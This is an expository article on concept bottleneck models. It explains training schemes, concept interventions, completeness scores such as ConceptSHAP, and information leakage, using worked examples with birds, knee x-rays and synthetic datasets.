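# Concept completeness scores and information leakage in concept bottleneck models

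## What a concept bottleneck model is and how people correct one

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a list of properties that people have named and labelled, such as "has a red wing", and then predicts its answer from those properties alone. The named properties are called concepts, and the narrow layer that holds them is the bottleneck. This design is useful because a person can read and edit the layer. For example, a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can change that one entry and see how this affects the predicted severity of the arthritis.

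How useful such an edit is depends on what information the layer contains. Completeness is the degree to which a set of concepts contains the information needed to recover the model's predictions or the true labels. Leakage is information in the learned concepts that the true values of those concepts don't contain. Researchers disagree about how to measure both and how much either matters.

Systems for recognising faces and animals used this design around 2009, before it had its current name. End-to-end networks, which go from pixels to answer without predicting named concepts in between, then overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with a method that works on almost any network. The method resizes one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, then adds a loss term that trains each neuron to predict the label of its concept.

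### The two parts, and four birds

The input is $x$, the true values of the $k$ concepts are $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$, and the task label is $y$. The concept encoder $g$ maps the input to predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted label, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The input can influence the predicted label only through $\hat{c}$. Some designs add a side channel, a second path from the input to the label predictor, to make up for concepts that nobody labelled. Koh and colleagues pointed out that a person can then no longer cleanly edit one concept, because the second path may carry information about the same concept.

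A small invented case will do for most purposes. Suppose a park has four equally common species of bird:

| Species | Red wing ($c_1$) | Pointed beak ($c_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

The encoder turns a photograph into two numbers, say 0.9 for the red wing and 0.8 for the pointed beak, and the label predictor turns those two numbers into "species A".

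### Three ways to train one

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. All three use a concept loss $L_{C_j}$, which penalises errors on concept $j$, and a task loss $L_Y$, which penalises errors on the label. The schemes differ in which part of the model each loss is used to train.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, each on true labels:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

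Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the encoder's output instead of on the true concepts:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

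Only joint training lets task errors change how the encoder predicts concepts. In sequential training, the encoder is trained without the species labels, but the label predictor learns from the encoder's output and can use any regularity in it. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn those regularities.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept loss counts. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network; as it goes to infinity, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which gave $\lambda = 1$ for a set of knee x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for CUB, a set of bird photographs. The CUB loss sums over 112 concepts, so even at $\lambda = 0.01$ the concept losses together carry about the same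 weight as the task loss.

On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an end-to-end network of the same shape. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the individual concepts wrong. Letting the task loss adjust the concepts therefore recovered most of the lost classification accuracy without visibly changing concept accuracy. Much of the later debate over leakage is about what that adjustment consists of.

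### Hard, soft and logit concepts

A second design choice is what the encoder passes to the label predictor for each concept. The encoder's raw output for a concept is a logit $\ell$, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts it to a probability, so a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90 and a logit of 1.4 becomes 0.80. A model with logit concepts passes on the logit, and a model with soft concepts passes on the probability. A model with hard concepts applies a threshold to the probability, usually 0.5, and passes on 0 or 1, so both example logits become 1.

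Unlike the threshold, the sigmoid preserves the difference between the two birds. Different logits always give different probabilities, so in principle the two forms hold the same information. The choice between them still affects training. When Koh and colleagues connected the joint model's label predictor to probabilities instead of logits, its error on CUB rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squeezing the logits into probabilities makes optimisation harder.

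Discarding the difference can also remove useful information. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a toy dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for every example of one class, so uncertainty about the concept is a clue to the class. A label predictor can use that clue if it receives 0.5, but not if the value is forced to 0 or 1.

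Names such as "hard" and "soft" can mislead because many authors use them to describe both the concept values and the training scheme. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for an independently trained model with binary concepts, and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained ones. But an independently trained model doesn't have to use hard concepts. In the independent model in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for example, the label predictor trains on true 0s and 1s but receives probabilities at test time.

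### One intervention, step by step

In an intervention, a person replaces a concept's predicted value with their own at test time. For example, they might do this for a photograph of species A in deep shade.

1. The encoder outputs 0.2 for the red wing and 0.9 for the pointed beak.
2. The label predictor takes (0.2, 0.9) and returns species C, the bird with a pointed beak and no red wing.
3. A birdwatcher reads the two concepts, looks at the photograph, and sees that the wing is red after all.
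4. She overwrites 0.2 with 1 and leaves the beak alone.
5. The label predictor runs again, now on (1, 0.9), and returns species A.

The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so the next shaded photograph may produce the same mistake. The edit also doesn't represent cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the "swelling" entry can still improve the diagnosis because the label predictor relies on the correlation.

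The fourth step needs a workaround when the concepts are logits, because the label predictor takes numbers on an unbounded scale and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues collected the encoder's logits for each concept over the training data. They set a concept to "no" by inserting the 5th percentile of its logits, and to "yes" by inserting the 95th. If the red-wing logits had a 5th percentile of −6 and a 95th of 4, the birdwatcher's correction would enter the model as 4, a probability of about 0.98.

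Koh and colleagues call the rule ad hoc, and it can work poorly for rare concepts. Some CUB concepts hold for only 10 of the 200 species, or about one training image in twenty. The 95th percentile then falls near the border between birds that have the property and birds that lack it, so when a person answers "yes", the label predictor may receive a value that only weakly indicates the property. Koh and colleagues suspected that the rule partly explained why corrections helped their sequential and joint models less than their independent one. The joint model that passed on probabilities, where a person can enter 0 or 1, responded better to corrections, although its error was higher before any were made.

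On CUB they also corrected concepts in groups. The dataset splits wing colour into many yes-or-no concepts (red, black, brown and so on), and a person who looks at the wing answers all of them at once. If a body part was hidden in the photograph, they set its concepts to 0. They chose the groups at random and had to correct several to produce a large gain. On the knee x-rays, each concept was a graded clinical finding, and the order of correction was fixed in advance. Two corrections cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) later studied which concepts to correct first.

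In these experiments, a program rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher corrected the concepts, using the true labels from the dataset. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic, because a person could misjudge a concept. They also found that replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error in a joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ as low as 0.01.

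*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes interventions as hints as well as corrections. A radiologist who already knows about a bone spur can enter that concept before the model processes the image, which would be hard to do by altering pixels.

### Information in bits

The arguments over completeness and leakage use three quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

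$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

With four equally common species, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits, the equivalent of two well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Once the birdwatcher knows that the wing is red, only A and B remain, and 1 bit of uncertainty is left. The same holds if the wing is not red. So

$$I(C_1;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C_1) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

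Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for somebody who already knows a third variable. Given the wing, the beak settles the species:

$$I(C_2;Y \mid C_1) = H(Y \mid C_1) - H(Y \mid C_1, C_2) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The condition can change the result completely. If only species A and D lived in the park, every red-winged bird would have a pointed beak. The beak alone would still give 1 bit of information about the species, but it would add nothing for somebody who had already seen the wing.

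Encoder mistakes reduce the information a concept carries about the species. If a hard red-wing concept is wrong in one out of ten photographs of each species, its mutual information with the species drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. Soft and logit concepts take continuous values, so researchers have to estimate these quantities from samples instead of counting cases as in the park example.

### The datasets

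CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph. The attribute labels are noisy because a single crowdworker supplied each one, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous, for example. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species.

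Most later work follows this procedure. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that the resulting labels are class-level, so all training images of one species share the same concept values. A "true" concept value on CUB therefore describes the species and may be wrong for the bird in the picture, such as a young bird or a female whose plumage differs from the majority's.

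The concepts are also strongly correlated, as plots in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) show. A learned wing concept that predicts the beak therefore doesn't prove leakage, since the true wing label may predict the beak too. To control this correlation, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed three families of synthetic datasets with adjustable dependence between concepts. Parisini and colleagues use the same families and describe how to generate them.

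| Dataset | Input | Concepts | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy(δ) | 7 numbers | 3, the signs of three hidden numbers | whether at least two concepts hold |
| dSprites(γ) | 64 × 64 black-and-white images of a square, ellipse or heart | 5, from shape, size, rotation and the two position coordinates | 8 classes |
| 3dshapes(γ) | 64 × 64 colour images of a solid in a room | 6, from the hues of floor, wall and object, and from size, shape and orientation | 12 classes |

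In TabularToy, δ is the correlation between the hidden numbers. In the two image families, γ ranges from 0, where the concepts are independent, to 4 or 5. The image labels follow branching rules. In dSprites, the class of a square or an ellipse depends on its size and rotation, and the class of a heart depends on its position, so two of the five concepts don't affect the class of any given image.

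TabularToy is small enough to work out by hand. With δ = 0, each concept alone gives 0.19 bits about the label, while all three together give the full 1 bit. Without the third concept, the other two give 0.5 bits, because they determine the label when they agree, but both labels are equally likely when they differ.

### Two questions about the bottleneck

Espinosa Zarlenga writes the requirement that the concepts hold enough information as $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, which means that once the true concepts are known, the input adds almost nothing about the label. In the park example, wing and beak together meet this requirement. Wing alone leaves out 1 bit of information about the species, provided that the photograph determines the species. Completeness scores are a related measure for trained models. They test how well a model's predictions can be recovered from a set of concepts.

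A learned concept can carry more information than its name describes. Suppose the model has only the red-wing concept, in soft form, and the encoder outputs 0.9 for species A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. With a threshold of 0.5, its concept accuracy is perfect. But the four values identify the four species, so the learned concept carries 2 bits about the species, while the true concept carries 1. The extra bit is concept-task leakage. It is also interconcept leakage, because the values reveal the shape of the beak, while the true wing colour gives no information about it. When the beak concept is missing, joint training favours this leakage because the extra bit removes the task error and raises the concept loss only slightly.

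## The view that a concept set suffices when predictions can be recovered from it

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that concept sets need a separate score for sufficiency, because a set can matter to a network's predictions and still leave most of those predictions unexplained. They published a revised version at NeurIPS in 2020. They wanted to explain an ordinary trained network rather than a CBM, by finding concepts in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. Researchers on CBMs later adopted the idea, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites the 2019 paper for the assumption, implicit in most CBMs, that the training concepts describe the task completely.

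A well-known method at the time, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), tests each concept separately. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped images from those for other images. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the network's output for "zebra". If the score differs clearly from the scores for random directions, stripes are salient.

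A concept such as stripes may be salient without being enough to recover a network's predictions. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a case where several concepts are each mildly related to a prediction but nobody has found the critical one. Each of these concepts would pass if tested individually. The paper proposes discarding everything in the activations except the concepts and trying to recover the predictions from what remains. If that fails, the network is probably using information outside the set.

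### Building the score

Yeh and colleagues write $f$ for the whole network and $g$ for the map from concepts back to activations, which is roughly the reverse of a CBM's encoder. Computing the score takes five steps.

1. Cut the network at some layer. The lower part $\phi$ turns the input into activations and the upper part $h$ turns activations into class scores, so $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. The input comes in $T$ parts, such as patches of a photograph, and each part has its own vector of $d$ activations.
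2. Represent each of the $m$ concepts as a direction among the activations, a vector $c_j$ of length 1.
3. Score every part on every concept with the dot product $\langle \phi(x_t), c_j \rangle$, which is large when the activations point in the concept's direction. Set scores below a threshold $\beta$ to 0. The input has now shrunk to a list $v_c(x)$ of $T \times m$ numbers.
4. Train a map $g$ from this list back to a full set of activations. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer neural network.
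5. Feed the rebuilt activations to $h$, whose weights stay fixed, and count how often the resulting answer matches the true label.

The completeness score compares this accuracy with the network's own, after subtracting from both the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$:

$$\eta(c_1,\dots,c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

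The symbol $\sup_g$ means the best accuracy any map $g$ could reach. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 10 equally common classes with an accuracy of 0.90, and predictions made through the concepts reach 0.74. Guessing gives 0.10, so the score is $(0.74 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.80$. The concepts preserve four fifths of the network's advantage over guessing. With two equally common classes, the same accuracies would give $(0.74 - 0.50)/(0.90 - 0.50) = 0.60$.

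Researchers need to choose $a_r$ carefully when classes are unequal in size. If nine in ten x-rays are healthy, a rule that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time without using any concept. For a network with an accuracy of 0.95, setting $a_r$ to 0.50 gives that rule a completeness of 0.89. Setting $a_r$ to 0.90, the share of the most common class, gives the rule a completeness of 0.

The first version of the paper didn't use $g$. Yeh and colleagues projected the activations onto the span of the concept vectors, passed the projection to $h$, and compared the resulting loss with the original. They also proposed a variant that subtracts the projection from the activations and measures how much the predictions still vary. If they hardly vary, the concepts contained nearly all the useful information. Under strict conditions, including that $h$ preserves distances exactly, they proved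 that the top $m$ principal components of the activations maximise the projection score. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, and they needn't mean anything to a person. The later version's learned map $g$ can recover information that a plain projection leaves in a form $h$ can't use, but the score then depends on how well the map is trained.

### Leaving out one concept

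Yeh and colleagues use the function XOR, or "exclusive or", to show how much omitting a single concept can lower the completeness score. XOR takes a list of 0s and 1s and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the input consists of $m$ independent fair coin tosses, the model returns their XOR, and each toss is a concept. All $m$ concepts together determine the model's output, so their score is 1.

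Removing the last concept lowers the score to 0, although two of the three concepts remain. If the first two tosses came up 1 and 0, the answer is 1 if the third is 0, and 0 if the third is 1. Both are equally likely, so the best accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing. Any group that lacks one member carries 0 bits of information about the answer, and adding the missing member supplies the whole bit. Anyone who built a concept set by adding the most informative candidate at each step would therefore see no progress until the last one.

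The score can also stay the same when a concept is added in cases less extreme than XOR. In TabularToy with independent concepts, one concept predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.75, and adding a second doesn't improve this. For a perfectly accurate model, one, two and three concepts therefore score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, although each concept adds information about the label. The second concept helps to tell which predictions are reliable, but the score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how often the best prediction is right.

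### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

The score belongs to a set. To divide it among the members, Yeh and colleagues borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. They call the result ConceptSHAP. For a concept $c_i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, it is

$$s_i(\eta) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

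The term in brackets is the gain in completeness from adding $c_i$ to a group $S$ of concepts. The fraction weights the groups so that the sum is the average gain over every order in which the concepts could be added.

Suppose birdwatchers in the park with four species also record a red tail, which every red-winged bird has and no other bird does. Any one concept narrows four species to two, which gives an accuracy of 0.50 and, with a perfect model, a score of $(0.50 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 1/3$. Wing and tail together also score 1/3, while the beak with either of them scores 1. The beak raises the score by 1/3 when it is added first and by 2/3 when it is added later, so its average over all orders is 5/9. The wing raises the score by 1/3 when it is added first, by 2/3 when it is added second after the beak, and by nothing in the other orders, so its average is 2/9, as is the tail's.

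This division is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the score of the whole set (efficiency), interchangeable concepts get equal shares (symmetry), a concept that never changes the score gets nothing (dummy), and if two scores are added, each concept's shares are added too (additivity). But a concept's share depends on the other concepts in the set as well as on its role in the network. If the birdwatchers stop recording tails, the wing's share rises from 2/9 to 1/2, although the network has not changed.

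The number of groups doubles with each added concept, so for larger sets Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares by regression. They also defined a version for a single class, which uses only that class's inputs. The average of the class scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall score.

### Tests on shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues used completeness to find concepts as well as to judge them. Their algorithm searches for concept vectors that maximise the score. Other terms in the objective keep each vector close to the image patches that best match it and apart from the other vectors.

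To check the results against a known answer, they generated images from 15 possible shapes, each present with probability 0.5 and given a random colour and position. The 15 yes-or-no targets depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one target was the presence of shape 3 and another was the XOR of shapes 2 and 3. Each discovery method had to return five concepts. The methods used for comparison were k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and the earlier algorithm ACE, which clusters pieces of images (here either square patches or irregular "superpixels") by their activations.

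Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning then judged the concepts. For each concept, a student saw the 10 best-matching images and picked the shape the images most clearly shared. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method. An automated test measured how accurately the concept directions detected the five relevant shapes.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common choice, out of 5 | Automated alignment |
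|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 | – |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The students found all five shapes only with the new method. The others tended to return one shape twice, mix two shapes in one concept, or pick up irrelevant shapes. The new method also had the highest completeness scores, but that is weak evidence because the algorithm maximises them. The students' answers are better evidence, but the case was easy because the data were built so that five clearly defined shapes explained everything, and the experimenters knew to ask for five.

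Natural images have no such known set of correct concepts. On Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes, the algorithm looked for 70 concepts in a network with an accuracy of 0.9, and removing near-duplicates left 53. One of them matched patches of grass and was among the most important concepts for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A complete set can thus include the background as well as the animal. That is useful to know about the network, but someone who wants a classifier to recognise animals by their bodies might not accept grass as a concept.

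In the third test, a network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, again with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts, each matched to stretches of ten words, reached a completeness of 0.97. If chance is 0.50, the concepts alone give an accuracy of about 0.89. The ConceptSHAP shares were 0.280 and 0.306 for the two negative concepts and 0.174 and 0.141 for the two positive ones. They add up to 0.90 instead of the 0.97 that the efficiency condition requires, perhaps because they are estimates.

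Recovering a prediction from a concept doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. If only species A and D lived in the park, wing colour would recover every answer of a network that used only beaks. Yeh and colleagues therefore also changed the input. They appended five typical phrases for one concept to every test review and measured the average prediction, which was initially 0.516. Phrases for the two negative concepts lowered it to 0.103 and 0.364, and phrases for the two positive ones raised it to 0.594 and 0.678. The negative concept with the larger ConceptSHAP share had the smaller effect, which is possible because the share and the effect on a prediction are different quantities. Yeh and colleagues suspected that this concept helped with mildly negative reviews, which the other negative concept missed.

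### The choice of the map

The definition uses the best possible $g$, but a researcher always works with a particular one. A low score can therefore mean that concepts are missing or that the map $g$ was too weak to use them. Yeh and colleagues varied $\beta$ and the weights of the two extra terms on the synthetic images, and completeness stayed above 0.93 over a wide range. Those tests don't show how much the score would change with a different kind of map.

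At the other extreme, an unrestricted $g$ makes the fixed upper part $h$ almost irrelevant. As long as $h$ returns each class for some set of activations, $g$ can compute the best prediction from the concepts and output activations that make $h$ return it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar accordingly describe the accuracy in the numerator as that of the best possible classifier given only the concept scores. They suggest optimising over a flexible class of functions, such as deep networks. They also describe how to apply the score to a dataset without a model, by replacing $\phi$ and $h$ with identity functions. If the score is too low, they advise labelling more concepts.

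Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, extracted concepts from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph or whole graphs such as molecules. Their method clusters the activations of the last layer that pools information from neighbouring nodes, and each of the $k$ clusters is a concept. The completeness score is the accuracy of a single decision tree that predicts the label directly from the assigned concepts. They preferred a tree to logistic regression because a linear boundary may not separate the clusters. If the label is the XOR of two tosses, a linear rule gets at most three of the four combinations right, so the complete set would score 0.5 with such a rule and 1 with a two-level tree.

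On BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph of 700 nodes with 80 small house-shaped patterns attached, the score was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15. Magister and colleagues recommend using it in this way to choose the number of clusters, alongside a visual check for redundant ones. The next table sorts their seven datasets by how far the score exceeds the network's own accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Completeness score | Difference |
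|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.899 | 0.967 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | +0.048 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 | −0.312 |

The completeness scores are accuracies that aren't corrected for chance, so they aren't comparable with the scores for animals and film reviews. The Mutagenicity task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Magister and colleagues take the score of 0.713 to mean that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset. But if the two classes were equally common, guessing would reach 0.50, and the corrected score would be $0.213/0.369 = 0.58$.

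### Recovering labels or recovering predictions

In four of the seven rows, the concepts predict the label more accurately than the network does. This can happen if the tree is trained to predict the true labels, as the map is in the score of Yeh and colleagues, because the tree can then be right where the network is wrong. In that case, a tree with a perfect score could still disagree with the network. On BA-Grid, the network is wrong on about 5% of the nodes, so a tree that was always right would disagree with it on those nodes.

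The disagreement can be much larger. Suppose two predictors are each right on 90 out of 100 photographs. They never disagree if they fail on the same 10 and give the same wrong answers, but they disagree on 20 if their failures have no photographs in common. The completeness score is 1 in both cases because it compares only the two accuracies. In the worked case, where accuracies of 0.90 and 0.74 give a score of 0.80, the predictors could disagree on anywhere from 16% to 36% of the inputs.

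Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, removed the true labels from the calculation by setting $y$ to the model's own prediction. In their example, a model decides on loans, and whether an applicant repaid is irrelevant to how much the applicant's profession influenced the decision. With this change, the two predictors that fail on different photographs no longer count as equivalent. They agree on 80% of the inputs, so with 10 classes the score is $(0.80 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.78$ instead of 1.

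For a single yes-or-no concept and a model with yes-or-no predictions, both written as $+1$ or $-1$, Feng and colleagues also proved that nobody needs to train a map. The best accuracy from the concept is

$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell \in \{1,-1\}} \big|E[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot P(c(x) = \ell)$$

where $h(x)$ is now the model's prediction. Suppose 40% of images have stripes, and the model predicts "zebra" for 90% of the striped images and 20% of the others. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so $S = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.84$. Direct counting gives the same result. The best rule is to guess "zebra" whenever there are stripes, which matches the model on $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.84$ of the images.

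This removes the choice of map from the score, but only for one concept. One could extend the counting to several hard concepts by finding the model's most frequent answer for each combination of values. But twenty concepts have about a million combinations, and most datasets would contain only a small fraction of them.

Feng and colleagues relate completeness to sufficiency and, under fairly restrictive conditions, TCAV to necessity. For example, being a Persian cat is sufficient for being feline, and being feline is necessary for being a Persian cat. Sufficiency has a stricter meaning in the formula for $S$, which also sums over images without the concept. "Persian cat" would do poorly as the only concept for "feline", since an image without a Persian cat could still show another feline, such as a lion.

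### Completeness in bits

Work on CBMs also defines completeness through the true concept values, with no map and no accuracy. One such definition is Espinosa Zarlenga's condition that $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a set incomplete when it can't fully explain the label, which implies $H(Y \mid C) > 0$. A complete set in their sense has $H(Y \mid C) = 0$, so the concepts leave no uncertainty about the label. An identity connects the two quantities:

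$$H(Y \mid C) = I(Y;X \mid C) + H(Y \mid X, C)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the label that remains when both the concepts and the whole input are known. If the input determines the label, this term is 0 and the two definitions are equivalent. Verghese and colleagues assume that an ideal model can read every relevant concept from the input, named or not, and that these concepts determine the label.

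The definitions differ when labels are noisy. Suppose that wing and beak identify the four species, but the park's record-keeper enters a wrong species for one photograph in ten, at random and regardless of what the photograph shows. The photograph then adds no information about the recorded label beyond the two concepts, so $I(Y;X \mid C) = 0$ and the set is complete under the conditional-information form. But uncertainty about whether the label is wrong accounts for 0.47 bits, and uncertainty about which of the three wrong species it names adds $0.1 \times \log_2 3 = 0.16$ bits. So $H(Y \mid C)$ is about 0.63 bits, and the set is incomplete under the entropy form. Adding a concept that is visible in the photographs could not reduce this uncertainty. The completeness score agrees with the conditional-information form here. Its ratio is 1, because 0.90 is the highest accuracy on the recorded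 labels that either the concepts or any model can reach.

Papers on leakage sometimes treat the two definitions as one. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar et al., 2025) equates the concepts not fully determining the label with $p(y \mid c) \neq p(y \mid c, x)$. In the park with the careless record-keeper, the concepts don't fully determine the label, yet the two probabilities are equal. $I(Y;X \mid C)$ is the better guide for deciding whether to label more concepts, because it excludes uncertainty that no concept in the input could remove.

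Both definitions use true concept values, while the score of Yeh and colleagues uses values that a network extracts from the input. CUB's concept labels are class-level, so $H(Y \mid C) = 0$ as long as no two species share the same values, even if a photograph is too dark to show the bird.

Extracted values can also contain more information than the true ones. With a flexible map, the leaky red-wing concept that takes a different value for each of the four species has a completeness of 1. The true wing colour scores 1/3, as do the four leaky values after rounding to 0 or 1, so the difference comes entirely from leakage. In a CBM without a side channel, the learned concepts always recover the model's own predictions, because the label predictor has no other input. Testing whether the named properties suffice therefore requires computing the score from their true values.

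## The view that leaked information is a defect to be removed

Suppose a CBM predicts whether a patient will need surgery from one concept, whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. Half of the patients with a bone spur will need surgery, and the encoder outputs 0.9 for that half and 0.8 for the other. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect, as in the red-wing example. But a label predictor that answers "surgery" for any value above 0.85 is also right every time, because the decimals carry other information the encoder has picked up from the image, such as cartilage thickness.

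Joint training strongly favours such leakage, as a short calculation shows. The usual concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If every bone spur got 0.9, the loss would be 0.105. If half got 0.9 and the rest got 0.8, it would average 0.164. This increase of 0.059 allows the task loss to fall from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to almost 0. The gap therefore lowers the total loss unless the concept weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. A smaller gap, between 0.90 and 0.89, would lower the total loss until $\lambda$ reached about 124, as long as the label predictor was steep enough to separate the two values.

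According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the field has traditionally held that leakage is always undesirable and should be eliminated. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this view. Its supporters have three main reasons for holding it.

One problem with leakage is that the explanation no longer accounts for the prediction. For example, the concept may be "bone spur present" for two patients, yet the model predicts surgery for only one of them. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) warn against the related mistake of concluding that increased tremors and Parkinson's disease are strongly correlated in the data because a model's predicted probability of tremors is a good indicator of the disease. That probability may be a good indicator because of other information it contains.

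Leakage also makes corrections unpredictable. If a radiologist confirms a bone spur by entering 1, the label predictor receives a value above 0.85 and returns "surgery". For a patient whose value was 0.8, the model had already identified the spur and predicted the label correctly, so her confirmation makes the prediction wrong.

The last reason is that leakage can hide shortcuts. Suppose the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 comes from a small mark that the surgical hospital prints on its x-rays. Someone who checks the concepts will find them all correct, and the fault will appear only when another hospital uses the model.

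### Leakage from an encoder trained without the task

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* linked leakage to joint training and suggested training the encoder without the task. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this remedy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values gave no information about the label. They trained the model sequentially with soft concepts. The true concepts could support only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

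A soft concept's value depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's decision boundary, and that distance varies with other features of the image. In the MNIST test, the values for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Lockhart and colleagues reproduced the effect with points on a plane. One of their datasets has four clusters, arranged so that the concept is easy to learn and useless for the task. A horizontal line separates the points that have the concept from those that lack it. If the encoder uses a point's height above this line as its logit, the cluster centres get these values:

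| Cluster centre | Concept | Label | Soft concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The pattern of decimals resembles the one in the bone-spur example, but here the encoder never had access to the labels. The label predictor's accuracy was 0.856 with the probabilities and 0.495 with thresholded values.

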